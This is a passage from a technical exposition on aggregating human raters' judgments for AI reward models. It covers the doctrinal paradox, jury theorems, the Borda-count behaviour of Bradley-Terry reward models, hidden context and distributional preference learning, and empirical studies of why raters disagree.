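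### Which agreements should count?

Gilboa and colleagues propose a narrower principle, which requires the group to be indifferent between two options only when all its members are indifferent and agree on how likely each outcome is. They prove that this principle holds exactly when the group's values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, the group made up of the two duellists gives each man a 50% chance of winning and prefers no duel.

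In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) suggest another test, which is whether any single belief could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails because no value of $p$ makes both $p$ and $1-p$ greater than five sixths. The two raters of the drug warning also fail. The three ibuprofen raters pass, because they can share all their beliefs about the two replies and still prefer the same one.

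Even agreement on the probabilities may not be enough. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the 2004 principle can bind a group to a shared preference that every member would drop after pooling their information. In an example of Mongin's, an urn holds 90% black balls and 10% white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn was even. Anyone who drew a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, and will put the chance at 10%. But if both report 10%, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

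Raters who each check part of an answer can make the same mistake. Suppose one rater finds a sign error in the first half of a calculation, another finds one in the second half, and each concludes that the final figure is wrong. The two errors may cancel, leaving the figure correct. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears if the two people tell each other their estimates, because each can then infer what the other saw.

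### The doctrinal paradox

A group can also reach different results depending on whether it combines its members' conclusions or their reasons. Legal scholars discovered this in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court that must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach. Another thinks the behaviour would have been a breach but finds no valid contract. The third finds both. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on the two issues separately, they find two to one that there was a contract and two to one that there was a breach, so the defendant is liable.

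List and Pettit prove that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the judgements of two or more people into judgements for the group, where the questions include two propositions, $P$ and $Q$, together with "$P$ and $Q$" and its denial. They set three conditions for the rule:

- **Universal domain.** The rule must work for every combination of judgements the members might hold, as long as each member is logical.
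- **Anonymity.** Swapping judgements between members must not change the result.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition must depend only on the members' judgements about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group must also be as logical as its members. It must accept each proposition or its denial, never both, and accept whatever follows from what it has accepted. No rule for combining the members' judgments can meet this requirement and the earlier ones together.

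The case of the three judges shows why. Let $P$ be "there was a contract" and $Q$ be "there was a breach". Two judges accept $P$, two accept $Q$ and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because a court that rejects "not both" has to accept "$P$ and $Q$", which implies the $P$ it rejected.

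A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. List and Pettit discuss appointing someone with the final say, requiring more than a simple majority, and encouraging discussion until views line up along a single dimension. A group can also give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion from them. A developer does something similar when they ask raters about separate criteria and compute the overall score from the answers.

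### Three raters, three faults

In a more troubling version of the paradox, the members all agree on the conclusion. Suppose an answer is unacceptable if it is false, rude or intrusive, and each of three raters finds a different fault.

| | False? | Rude? | Intrusive? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No | Reject |
| Rater 3 | No | No | Yes | Reject |
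| Majority | No | No | No | Reject |

All three raters reject the answer, so it fails a majority vote on their verdicts. But two of the three deny each fault, so the answer passes if they vote on each fault separately.

*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) studies this pattern using a panel of judges and notes that a journal editor could face it too. Suppose a paper must be valid, novel and interesting, and each of three referees rejects it for failing a different test. A majority would still pass it on each test. Combining reasons by majority never errs in the other direction, because if most raters find an answer acceptable overall, most must pass it on each criterion. *A General Method for Deciding About Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) shows this for two conditions.

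When several conditions must all hold, Nehring's remedy is to require more support for each one. With $K$ conditions, more than a share $1-1/K$ of the raters must agree that each is met. If there are three possible faults, more than two thirds of the raters must deny each one. Fewer than a third of the raters can then have reported any given fault in an accepted answer, so at least one rater found none, and the group can't accept an answer that everyone rejected. With three raters, any one of them can block an answer by reporting a fault. With a hundred, it takes 34 reports of rudeness to block an answer for being rude.

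The remedy doesn't work for every way of combining criteria. Nehring proves that if an answer has to meet at least three of five standards, any method that settles each standard separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless it simply follows one rater.

### What scores per criterion can add

A reward model trained on the overall verdicts would learn to avoid answers like the one in the table, but not which fault to avoid. One trained on the majority result for each criterion would learn that the answer has no faults. Both approaches discard information, and a calculation shows how much that matters.

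Suppose each of three faults is present in 20% of answers, independently of the others. An answer then has a 49% chance of containing at least one fault before anybody rates it. Suppose also that raters checking for a fault are right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer contains at least one fault after three rejections.

| What the developer knows | Chance of at least one fault |
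|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 49% |
| Three raters checked everything and rejected the answer | 69% |
| All three found the same fault and denied the other two | 77% |
| Each checked for one fault only, a different one, and found it | 75% |
| Each found a different fault and denied the other two | 26% |

The bottom row is the three-fault example. Its raters reported three faults but also denied faults six times, and together the denials are stronger evidence than the reports. Their unanimous rejection therefore raises the probability that the answer is acceptable, much as the two estimates of 10% in Mongin's urn example show that the number of white balls is even.

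The row above it has the same three verdicts and reported faults, and differs only in that no rater checked for the faults the others found. Asking raters to explain a rejection may not reveal this, because someone who writes "it's rude" hasn't said whether the answer is true. A form with a score for each criterion can reveal it if raters can mark a criterion as unchecked.

The result also depends on the kind of errors raters make. Suppose they notice only 40% of faults but report a fault in only 2% of cases where there is none. The chance that the answer in the bottom row has a fault then rises from 26% to 96%. These rates may be realistic for factual errors, which raters easily miss but rarely report by mistake once they have looked up the source. One complaint against two denials is weaker evidence of rudeness than of a factual error. A developer who collects separate scores for each criterion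 therefore shouldn't apply the same majority rule to every criterion.

### Choosing for oneself or for someone else

Nehring thinks that whether a group may overrule its members' unanimous verdict depends on whose interests are at stake. He imagines two people considering an investment that returns ten times the stake if two independent events both happen and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One investor puts the chances of the two events at 90% and 10%, and the other at 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and would refuse. But if they average their estimates, they get 50% for each event, which makes the chance of success 25%, and the investment looks excellent.

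If the money belongs to the group's members, Nehring argues, there is a strong case for respecting their shared refusal to invest, even if it is a mistake. If they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences don't matter in themselves. Their estimates are only evidence about what is best for the child, so the group may combine them and invest.

Contractors who apply a company's standard are like the trustees. The principal can combine their findings on each criterion and overrule even a unanimous verdict if the evidence supports it. Users who choose the answer they would like to receive are more like people investing their own money. If they all reject an answer for different reasons, the principal shouldn't overrule them just because most of them found no fault with it on each criterion.

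### When varied reasons make a verdict stronger

Agreement can still be excellent evidence. The classic argument is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same chance $p$ of choosing it. With an odd number $n$ of voters, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

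If raters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of raters and approaches certainty. For raters who are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three raters, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. If raters are right only 40% of the time, adding more makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time.

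Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If three raters each choose the correct answer 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three choose it with probability $0.7^3=0.343$ and all three choose the wrong one with probability $0.3^3=0.027$. If both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the one they agree on has a 93% chance of being correct.

All of this depends on the raters being independent. If the three raters rely on the same web page, and the page is right 70% of the time, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one rater's opinion. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) describe the independence condition as "notoriously violated". From premises they consider defensible, they prove a more modest theorem, that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. In a later review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that the independence and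 competence of voters are in tension. This could happen with raters, since a shared guide may make each of them more accurate while giving them all the same blind spots.

Varied reasons can therefore strengthen a verdict. Suppose three raters prefer one piece of code to another. If all three judged by the clarity of the comments, well-written comments on broken code could fool them all. If one ran the code, another traced the logic by hand and the third recognised a standard solution, a single mistake is much less likely to explain their agreement. Each of these reasons is evidence about whether the code works. By contrast, the reasons in the three-fault example concern different faults, and each rater denies what the other two found.

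Agreement without shared reasons can also be valuable where no fact settles the matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended it in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People may agree that the law should protect endangered species even though some think we owe it to nature, others worry about ecosystems and others hope for new medicines. Sunstein argued that judges often do well to settle a case on grounds that people with different theories can accept. Doing so saves time, shows respect for those who disagree and leaves room for views to change.

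Sunstein and Mongin can both be right about the ibuprofen raters, because the raters' agreement bears on two separate questions. The first is which of the two replies is better. The short, accurate, cautious reply is better whether the principal cares about accuracy, brevity or caution, so a developer can be confident in it without knowing which, even though the raters disagree about the reasons.

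The other question is what rule to apply to new answers. The raters' agreement doesn't help here, because it fits all three goals equally well. A developer who considers the goals equally likely can do no better than chance at predicting whether the principal would choose the long, accurate answer C or the short, inaccurate answer D.

Judges who agree on a ruling but not on the reasons for it, as Sunstein describes, can leave the next case to later judges. But a reward model has to score C and D as soon as a chatbot produces them in training, using whatever weights it has learned.

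## What does a reward model learn when raters apply different standards?

Suppose the three raters from the medication example compare the long, accurate answer C with the short, inaccurate answer D equally often. Their chances of choosing C are 73%, 27% and 50%, so C wins half of the comparisons, and the reward model gives C and D the same score. Equal scores would be a mistake whether the principal wants accurate answers or short ones.

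The reward model can't do better because its input doesn't include who supplied each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They write a rater's utility as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the answer and $z$ is the hidden context. The context might be who the rater was, which standard the rater had been told to apply, something only the rater could see, or a random slip. Nearly all preference data contain some hidden context.

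Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This seriously harms the students who need the money for the sake of a small convenience to the majority.

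### Reward models rank answers by Borda count

Suppose raters compare pairs drawn evenly from a fixed set of $n$ answers. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$, pooled over all raters, with $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$. The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of beating another:

$$B(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a,b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in exactly this order, provided that it has unlimited labels and can score every answer separately. The proof is short. Where the loss is smallest, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

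$$\sum_b\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b p(a,b)\qquad\text{for every } a.$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. A higher score means more predicted wins, so answers with higher scores have higher Borda counts. This argument doesn't require the raters to share a standard. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

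If a rater always chooses the answer with the higher utility, an answer's percentile for that rater is roughly the share of other answers it beats. The Borda count is the average of these percentiles over all raters, so it reflects how many answers an answer beats but not how much higher its utility is.

### A minority with more at stake

Suppose that in the Pell Grant example, 80% of raters mildly prefer a reply that leaves the grant out, and 20% badly need a reply that includes it.

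| Reply | Utility for 80% of raters | Utility for 20% of raters | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the grant out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Includes the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

Including the grant is better on average. But if every rater chooses the reply with the higher utility, 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. The reward model fits them by setting $\sigma(\text{gap})=0.8$, so the reply without the grant leads by

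$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx 1.39.$$

The last step of training makes this worse. Under the usual objective, a lead of $\ln 4$ multiplies the chatbot's odds of leaving out the grant by $4^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength. At $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about a million, so a chatbot that mentioned the grant half the time before this step would practically never mention it afterward.

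If the 10 in the table were a 1, the average utility of including the grant would fall to 0.2, and leaving it out would be the better choice. But every rater would still choose the same way, so the labels and the reward model would be unchanged. A method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of cases like this to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context.

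It might seem that random mistakes would help, since raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose more consistently when more is at stake. They don't help enough. If the raters in the table behave this way, the share of labels for including the grant is

$$0.8\,\sigma(-1)+0.2\,\sigma(10)\approx 0.415.$$

A population in which everybody slightly prefers to leave the grant out, by 0.34 points, would also choose to include it 41.5% of the time, even though average utility in the first population favours including it by 1.2 points. The two populations can vote alike because $\sigma$ flattens out, so a utility gap of 10 raises the chance of a vote hardly more than a gap of 5 does. Halpern and colleagues explain that the labels would determine average utility only if the chance of a vote rose linearly with the gap.

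### When Borda count and average utility agree

The two orders coincide under some conditions. Each utility is the sum of its average over all hidden contexts and a deviation from that average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across answers and their distribution meets a mild condition. Ordinary slips of attention come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because utilities differ by 10 points for one reply and by 1 for the other.

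A reward model can rank answers wrongly even when a majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value answer $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer $b$ is valued at 3 by 90% of raters and at 1 by the other 10%, all of whom value $a$ at 0. Everyone values answer $c$ at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. But only 60% of raters prefer $a$ to each of the other answers, while 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. The Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the reward model puts $b$ first.

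Many developers replace each pair's labels with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests an answer wins. That rule would put $a$ first in this example. In the Pell Grant example, replacing the labels would turn an 80% majority into a unanimous one, and the data would no longer represent the students who need the grant.

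The Borda order also depends on which other answers are in the comparison set. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater and three answers. One type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers that the developer samples for comparison, the second also has the highest Borda count. At 4%, the first answer overtakes it, even though the raters' values are the same.

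More labels don't fix this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores fits all the preference rates, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry fit, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. To look for the effect in real data, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They found that a different mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking on 306 of the questions and the top option on 136.

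Language models are especially vulnerable to this because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others. It works, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

Another weakness of Borda count is that it rewards dishonesty. A rater who wants a particular answer to win can vote against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is the better of the two answers shown. But the rule favours answers that most people find acceptable. It also does not count how strongly people feel, which can be an advantage because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

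### An even split looks like indifference

Labels split 50/50 between A and B when half of the raters firmly prefer each answer, and also when nobody cares and everyone picks at random. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a simulation of two raters with strong, opposite preferences. Their pooled labels were close to 50/50 over large regions, and a reward model that assumed there was only one rater did not capture either rater's preferences.

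Asking the same person twice separates the two cases.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | A rater disagrees with their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split, with firm preferences | 50% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general formula. Record each label as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\tau$ be the variance, from one rater to another, of a rater's average label on the question. Then

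$$P(\text{different raters disagree})-P(\text{same rater disagrees})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The split population has $\tau=1$ and the indifferent one has $\tau=0$. Raters may also think the answers are tied or can't be compared, but the form makes them choose. Asking them the same question repeatedly can't distinguish this from ordinary wavering between the two answers, but adding a "no preference" button can.

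Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. The formula also assumes that raters make a fresh judgment the second time. A rater who first chose at random and then repeated the choice from memory would look like someone with a firm view. Even if every rater repeated their choice, we would learn only that raters differ persistently. We couldn't tell whether the students who want the grant value it at 10 or at 1, because they would choose it every time in both cases.

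Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the best average utility, and that two per rater determine the whole distribution of rater types. They assume that raters score answers by a weighted sum of known features, as in the medication example, and that the developer can choose the questions freely. The result is more optimistic than the impossibility proofs but doesn't contradict them, because it also depends on every rater's weights having the same overall length. This assumption rules out a rater who cares ten times as much as another about everything, so it fixes part of what the labels left open.

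Even then, one comparison per rater doesn't show how evenly the benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a principal who cares about inequality would prefer the first, and single comparisons can't distinguish the two. Ge and colleagues show that asking people whether they *strongly* prefer an answer can replace a second question.

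### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context, which they called distributional preference learning. The reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer in place of a single number. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. When a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

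where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for $a$ exceeds a score drawn for $b$. If the means are one point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted chance of preferring $a$ is 92%. If both are 2, it is 64%. Training can therefore widen an answer's distribution when labels involving it conflict. A second version, the categorical one, spreads each answer's probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

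The method also yields a measure of how much hidden context there is in a dataset:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu_a]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu_a]+\mathbb{E}[s_a^2]}.$$

This is the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. If it were 1, knowing the answer would be enough to know its score.

The researchers tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so reward models learned to apply the right standard to each kind of prompt. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on the small model Llama-2-7B.

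As hoped, $r^2$ was lower when the helpfulness and harmlessness data were combined than on either alone. In the version with normal distributions, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. In the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

They also collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful reply. The next table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often its scores matched human raters' judgments of which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

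| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distributions | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distributions, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

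The cautious versions score a reply by the value it has only a 1% chance of falling below. One jailbreak asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful reply had a higher mean score than the refusal, but it also had a wider distribution because it was good by one standard and bad by the other. The cautious versions therefore ranked the refusal higher.

The improvement came from the caution. Without it, both new reward models preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard reward model did. Caution suits this problem because the replies that scored differently under the two rating standards were the dangerous ones. But in the Pell Grant example caution would do harm, because a cautious developer would choose the reply that leaves out the grant. Even if a reward model learned the true means and spreads, that reply would have a mean of 0.8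 and a standard deviation of 0.4, against 2 and 4 for the reply that includes the grant.

The measure of hidden context also needs care because it depends on the method's assumptions. For instance, the loss draws the two answers' scores independently, although one rater applied one standard to both. Shirali and colleagues later proved that the usual estimators, which minimise an average loss, cannot reliably recover how much raters' utility gaps vary if the labels are anonymous. A drop in $r^2$ when two datasets are combined is a useful warning, but a single value means much less, since the categorical version gave the harmlessness data alone the same 0.53 that the other version gave the combined data.

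Since that 2023 work, researchers have tried several other approaches. Halpern and colleagues describe groups of reward models that together reproduce the split in the labels, and personalised ones that infer an individual's weights from a handful of choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses methods that infer hidden rater types and train a separate chatbot for each, but warns that two-way comparisons may not be enough to tell the types apart. MixDPO (2026) learns how strongly preferences affect choices across a population. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a similar scale but cautions that it need not measure raters' noise, because disagreement can also come from vague tasks or real differences in preference.

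Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot, without using scores, so that no rival chatbot's answers could beat its own more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, when raters' choices follow their utilities closely and each rater supplies one comparison, this comes close to the best guarantee on average utility that any method can offer. The standard method's worst-case guarantee is at least about twice as bad. But Nash learning doesn't recover the missing information. In the Pell Grant example, it would still leave the grant out, because 80% of raters prefer that.

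### Training the chatbot directly

Direct preference optimisation doesn't train a separate reward model, but it still has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues show that the method raises the probability of answers in the order of their Borda counts. They then ask how much a developer would need to know about the raters to aim for average utility.

Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to improve on the direct method. That method goes wrong because it treats the average of $\sigma(\text{gap})$ over raters as if it were $\sigma$ of the average gap. The error depends mainly on how much the gaps vary between raters, which can be estimated from two labels per person. The researchers use this estimate to add a correction term, though the corrected method is still an approximation. In a small simulation with three types of rater, it moved towards the answers with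 the best average, while the uncorrected method favoured a compromise.

With a label from every type of rater on every pair, the developer can do better. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which type $i$ prefers A to B. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^z$,

$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose A})}{P(\text{all types choose B})}=\prod_i\frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)}=e^{\sum_i\Delta_i}.$$

The sum in the exponent is the average gap times the number of types. So a developer who keeps only the pairs on which all types agree can recover average utility exactly, given enough data. Shirali and colleagues use this fact to build a consistent loss, one that leads to the right chatbot as the data grow.

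In the Pell Grant example, this method gets the right answer but discards almost all the data. The population can be modelled as five equal groups, four that prefer leaving the grant out by 1 point and one that prefers including it by 10, all of which make Bradley-Terry mistakes. The gaps sum to 6 points in favour of including the grant, so that is the right verdict, and unanimous votes for including it are about 400 times as common as unanimous votes against. But the five groups agree on only about one comparison in 190, and the developer has to throw away the rest. If the raters never made mistakes, the groups would never agree, and the developer would have nothing to learn from.

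Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss can also use the disagreements when there are more than three types of rater. The proof assumes that the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the loss depends on the answers only through the probabilities that the trained and original chatbots give them. A developer can instead train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses every label, but the developer has to know each rater's type and train several reward models.

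They also tried the consistent loss on a larger language model, Llama-3-8B, with three types of simulated rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for chatbots trained directly. These gains don't account for the discarded labels. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing new labels from the simulated raters until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

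### Does the principal want an average?

Most of this work takes average utility as the target, and Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for it. A rater's choices don't reveal the zero point of that rater's utility scale, so any rule that depends on zero points, such as making the worst-off rater as well off as possible, can rank the same answers differently when only the arbitrary zero points change. They prove that only weighted sums of the raters' utilities avoid this problem, and equal weights are the obvious choice. But they also call the choice a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

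For users who state their own wishes, an average has some appeal because, unlike a vote, it takes account of the student who needs the grant. But it requires a common unit, so that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and choices alone don't provide one. An average is also only necessary if the chatbot must treat everyone alike. If it could ask about a student's family income, it wouldn't have to trade one group's interests against the other's.

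Averaging is harder to defend when the raters are contractors who stand in for a principal. If a third of them misread their task and reward brevity, even a perfect average would give a third of the weight to brevity, which the principal never wanted to reward.

Sometimes the principal does hold several standards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the reward model averages them, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm, at a rate that depends partly on how many labels of each kind the developer collected. A principal who wants a chatbot to refuse certain requests, however useful the answer would be, needs a different rule, such as a minimum score for harmlessness. As in the doctrinal paradox, the result can depend on whether the standards are combined before or after the judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer can train a separate reward model for each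 standard and combine them explicitly, but only if somebody recorded which standard each rater was applying. This record takes one extra column when the labels are collected, and it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

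## How often do raters' reasons differ, and can the reasons they state be trusted?

The simplest way to find out which standard a rater applied is to ask the rater. Most researchers who have collected reasons along with labels studied textual entailment, a task in which people read a text and decide whether a statement about it is true, false or undetermined.

### The same label for different reasons

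In Riedler and colleagues' study of captions and photos, five people judged each of 225 statements twice, giving 2,250 annotations. The annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed. When judging from the caption, they rated their confidence at 5.4 out of 6 on average when all five agreed, and at 4.7 when they split three to two. In the pairs of explanations described earlier, annotators who kept the same label changed their reason 40% of the time, but that figure only compares reasons given by the same person.

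Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked 48 annotators to label 122 items and explain their choices, and collected at least ten explanations for each item. In 16 items (13%), annotators chose the same label for very different reasons. In one, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the statement to judge is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator called it false because the speaker was talking about winter. Another called it false because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. These two might well disagree about "I'm so sick of Mondays", which is false by the first annotator's reasoning but undetermined by the second's.

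*LiTEx* (2025) reports a much higher figure. It sorts explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning from the meaning of words or from knowledge of how the world usually works. Of 1,002 items with three explanations for the same label, 613 (61%) had more than one kind. The gap between 13% and 61% is partly due to how differences were counted, since Jiang and colleagues counted only explanations that were very different. The people who wrote the explanations in *LiTEx* also had to justify a label they were given, so their explanations show which reasons someone could give for a label, not why anyone chose it.

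In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same eight kinds of reasoning to explanations by people who had picked their own labels. For each item, they measured how much four annotators' kinds of reasoning overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the VariErr dataset, the overlap was 0.76 when all four chose the same label and 0.56 when they split two against two. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, the figures were 0.62 and 0.60, so the reasoning overlapped hardly more when annotators agreed on the label. Individual annotators also had different habits, with one relying on knowledge of how the world usually works in 54% of explanations and another in 16%.

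In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained a model on 488 VariErr items with 1,891 explanations. The model predicts the label a particular annotator would choose and writes the explanation that annotator would give. The best version's explanations scored 53 out of 100 on average for similarity in meaning to the real ones, ranging from 46 for one annotator to 60 for another. A person's reasons are therefore partly predictable, but these scores don't measure how often two annotators choose the same label for different reasons.

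These percentages don't apply directly to ratings of chatbot answers. Entailment annotators answer one narrow question, and even when their reasoning differs, they usually all want a correct reading of the text. Someone who compares two chatbot answers also has to decide which qualities matter, so raters' reasons can differ more, and a different reason is more likely to mean a different goal.

The chatbot studies show a wide range of reasons. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people chose between styles of apology from a chatbot and explained their choices. About half said they appreciated an explanation, while others praised the apology for being concise (7.5%) or detailed (4.5%). *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists 25 common reasons why people liked AI answers on political issues. These figures describe whole samples, so they don't measure the rate that matters here, which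 is how often two people who judge the same pair of answers prefer the same one for different reasons.

### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

The evidence on open disagreement is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers drew up a list of ten causes, grouped into four classes, from a sample of these disagreements. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

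| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
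| Refusals | One way of refusing or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or how to read an ambiguous prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than error. The last row covers mistakes in the answers, which some raters miss and others take more or less seriously. The researchers found no such mistake in 86% of the MultiPref disagreements and 76% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

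The researchers inferred these causes from the answers rather than from reasons the raters gave. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 examples from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference in length is also easier to see than what a rater believed. Someone reading a disagreement over the long, accurate answer C and the short, inaccurate answer D might attribute it to length when one rater had believed D's false claim.

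Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model can distinguish contested pairs from uncontested ones. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once on the majority's choice for each pair and once on every rater's label. For new pairs, they recorded the probability the model gave to the answer it scored higher.

| Training data | Pairs where nobody opposed the majority | Pairs where raters disagreed |
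|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority choices | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| HelpSteer2, majority choices | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The models were almost as confident on contested pairs as on the others, and in one case slightly more confident. The model trained on majority choices was even more confident, at 0.82, on MultiPref pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

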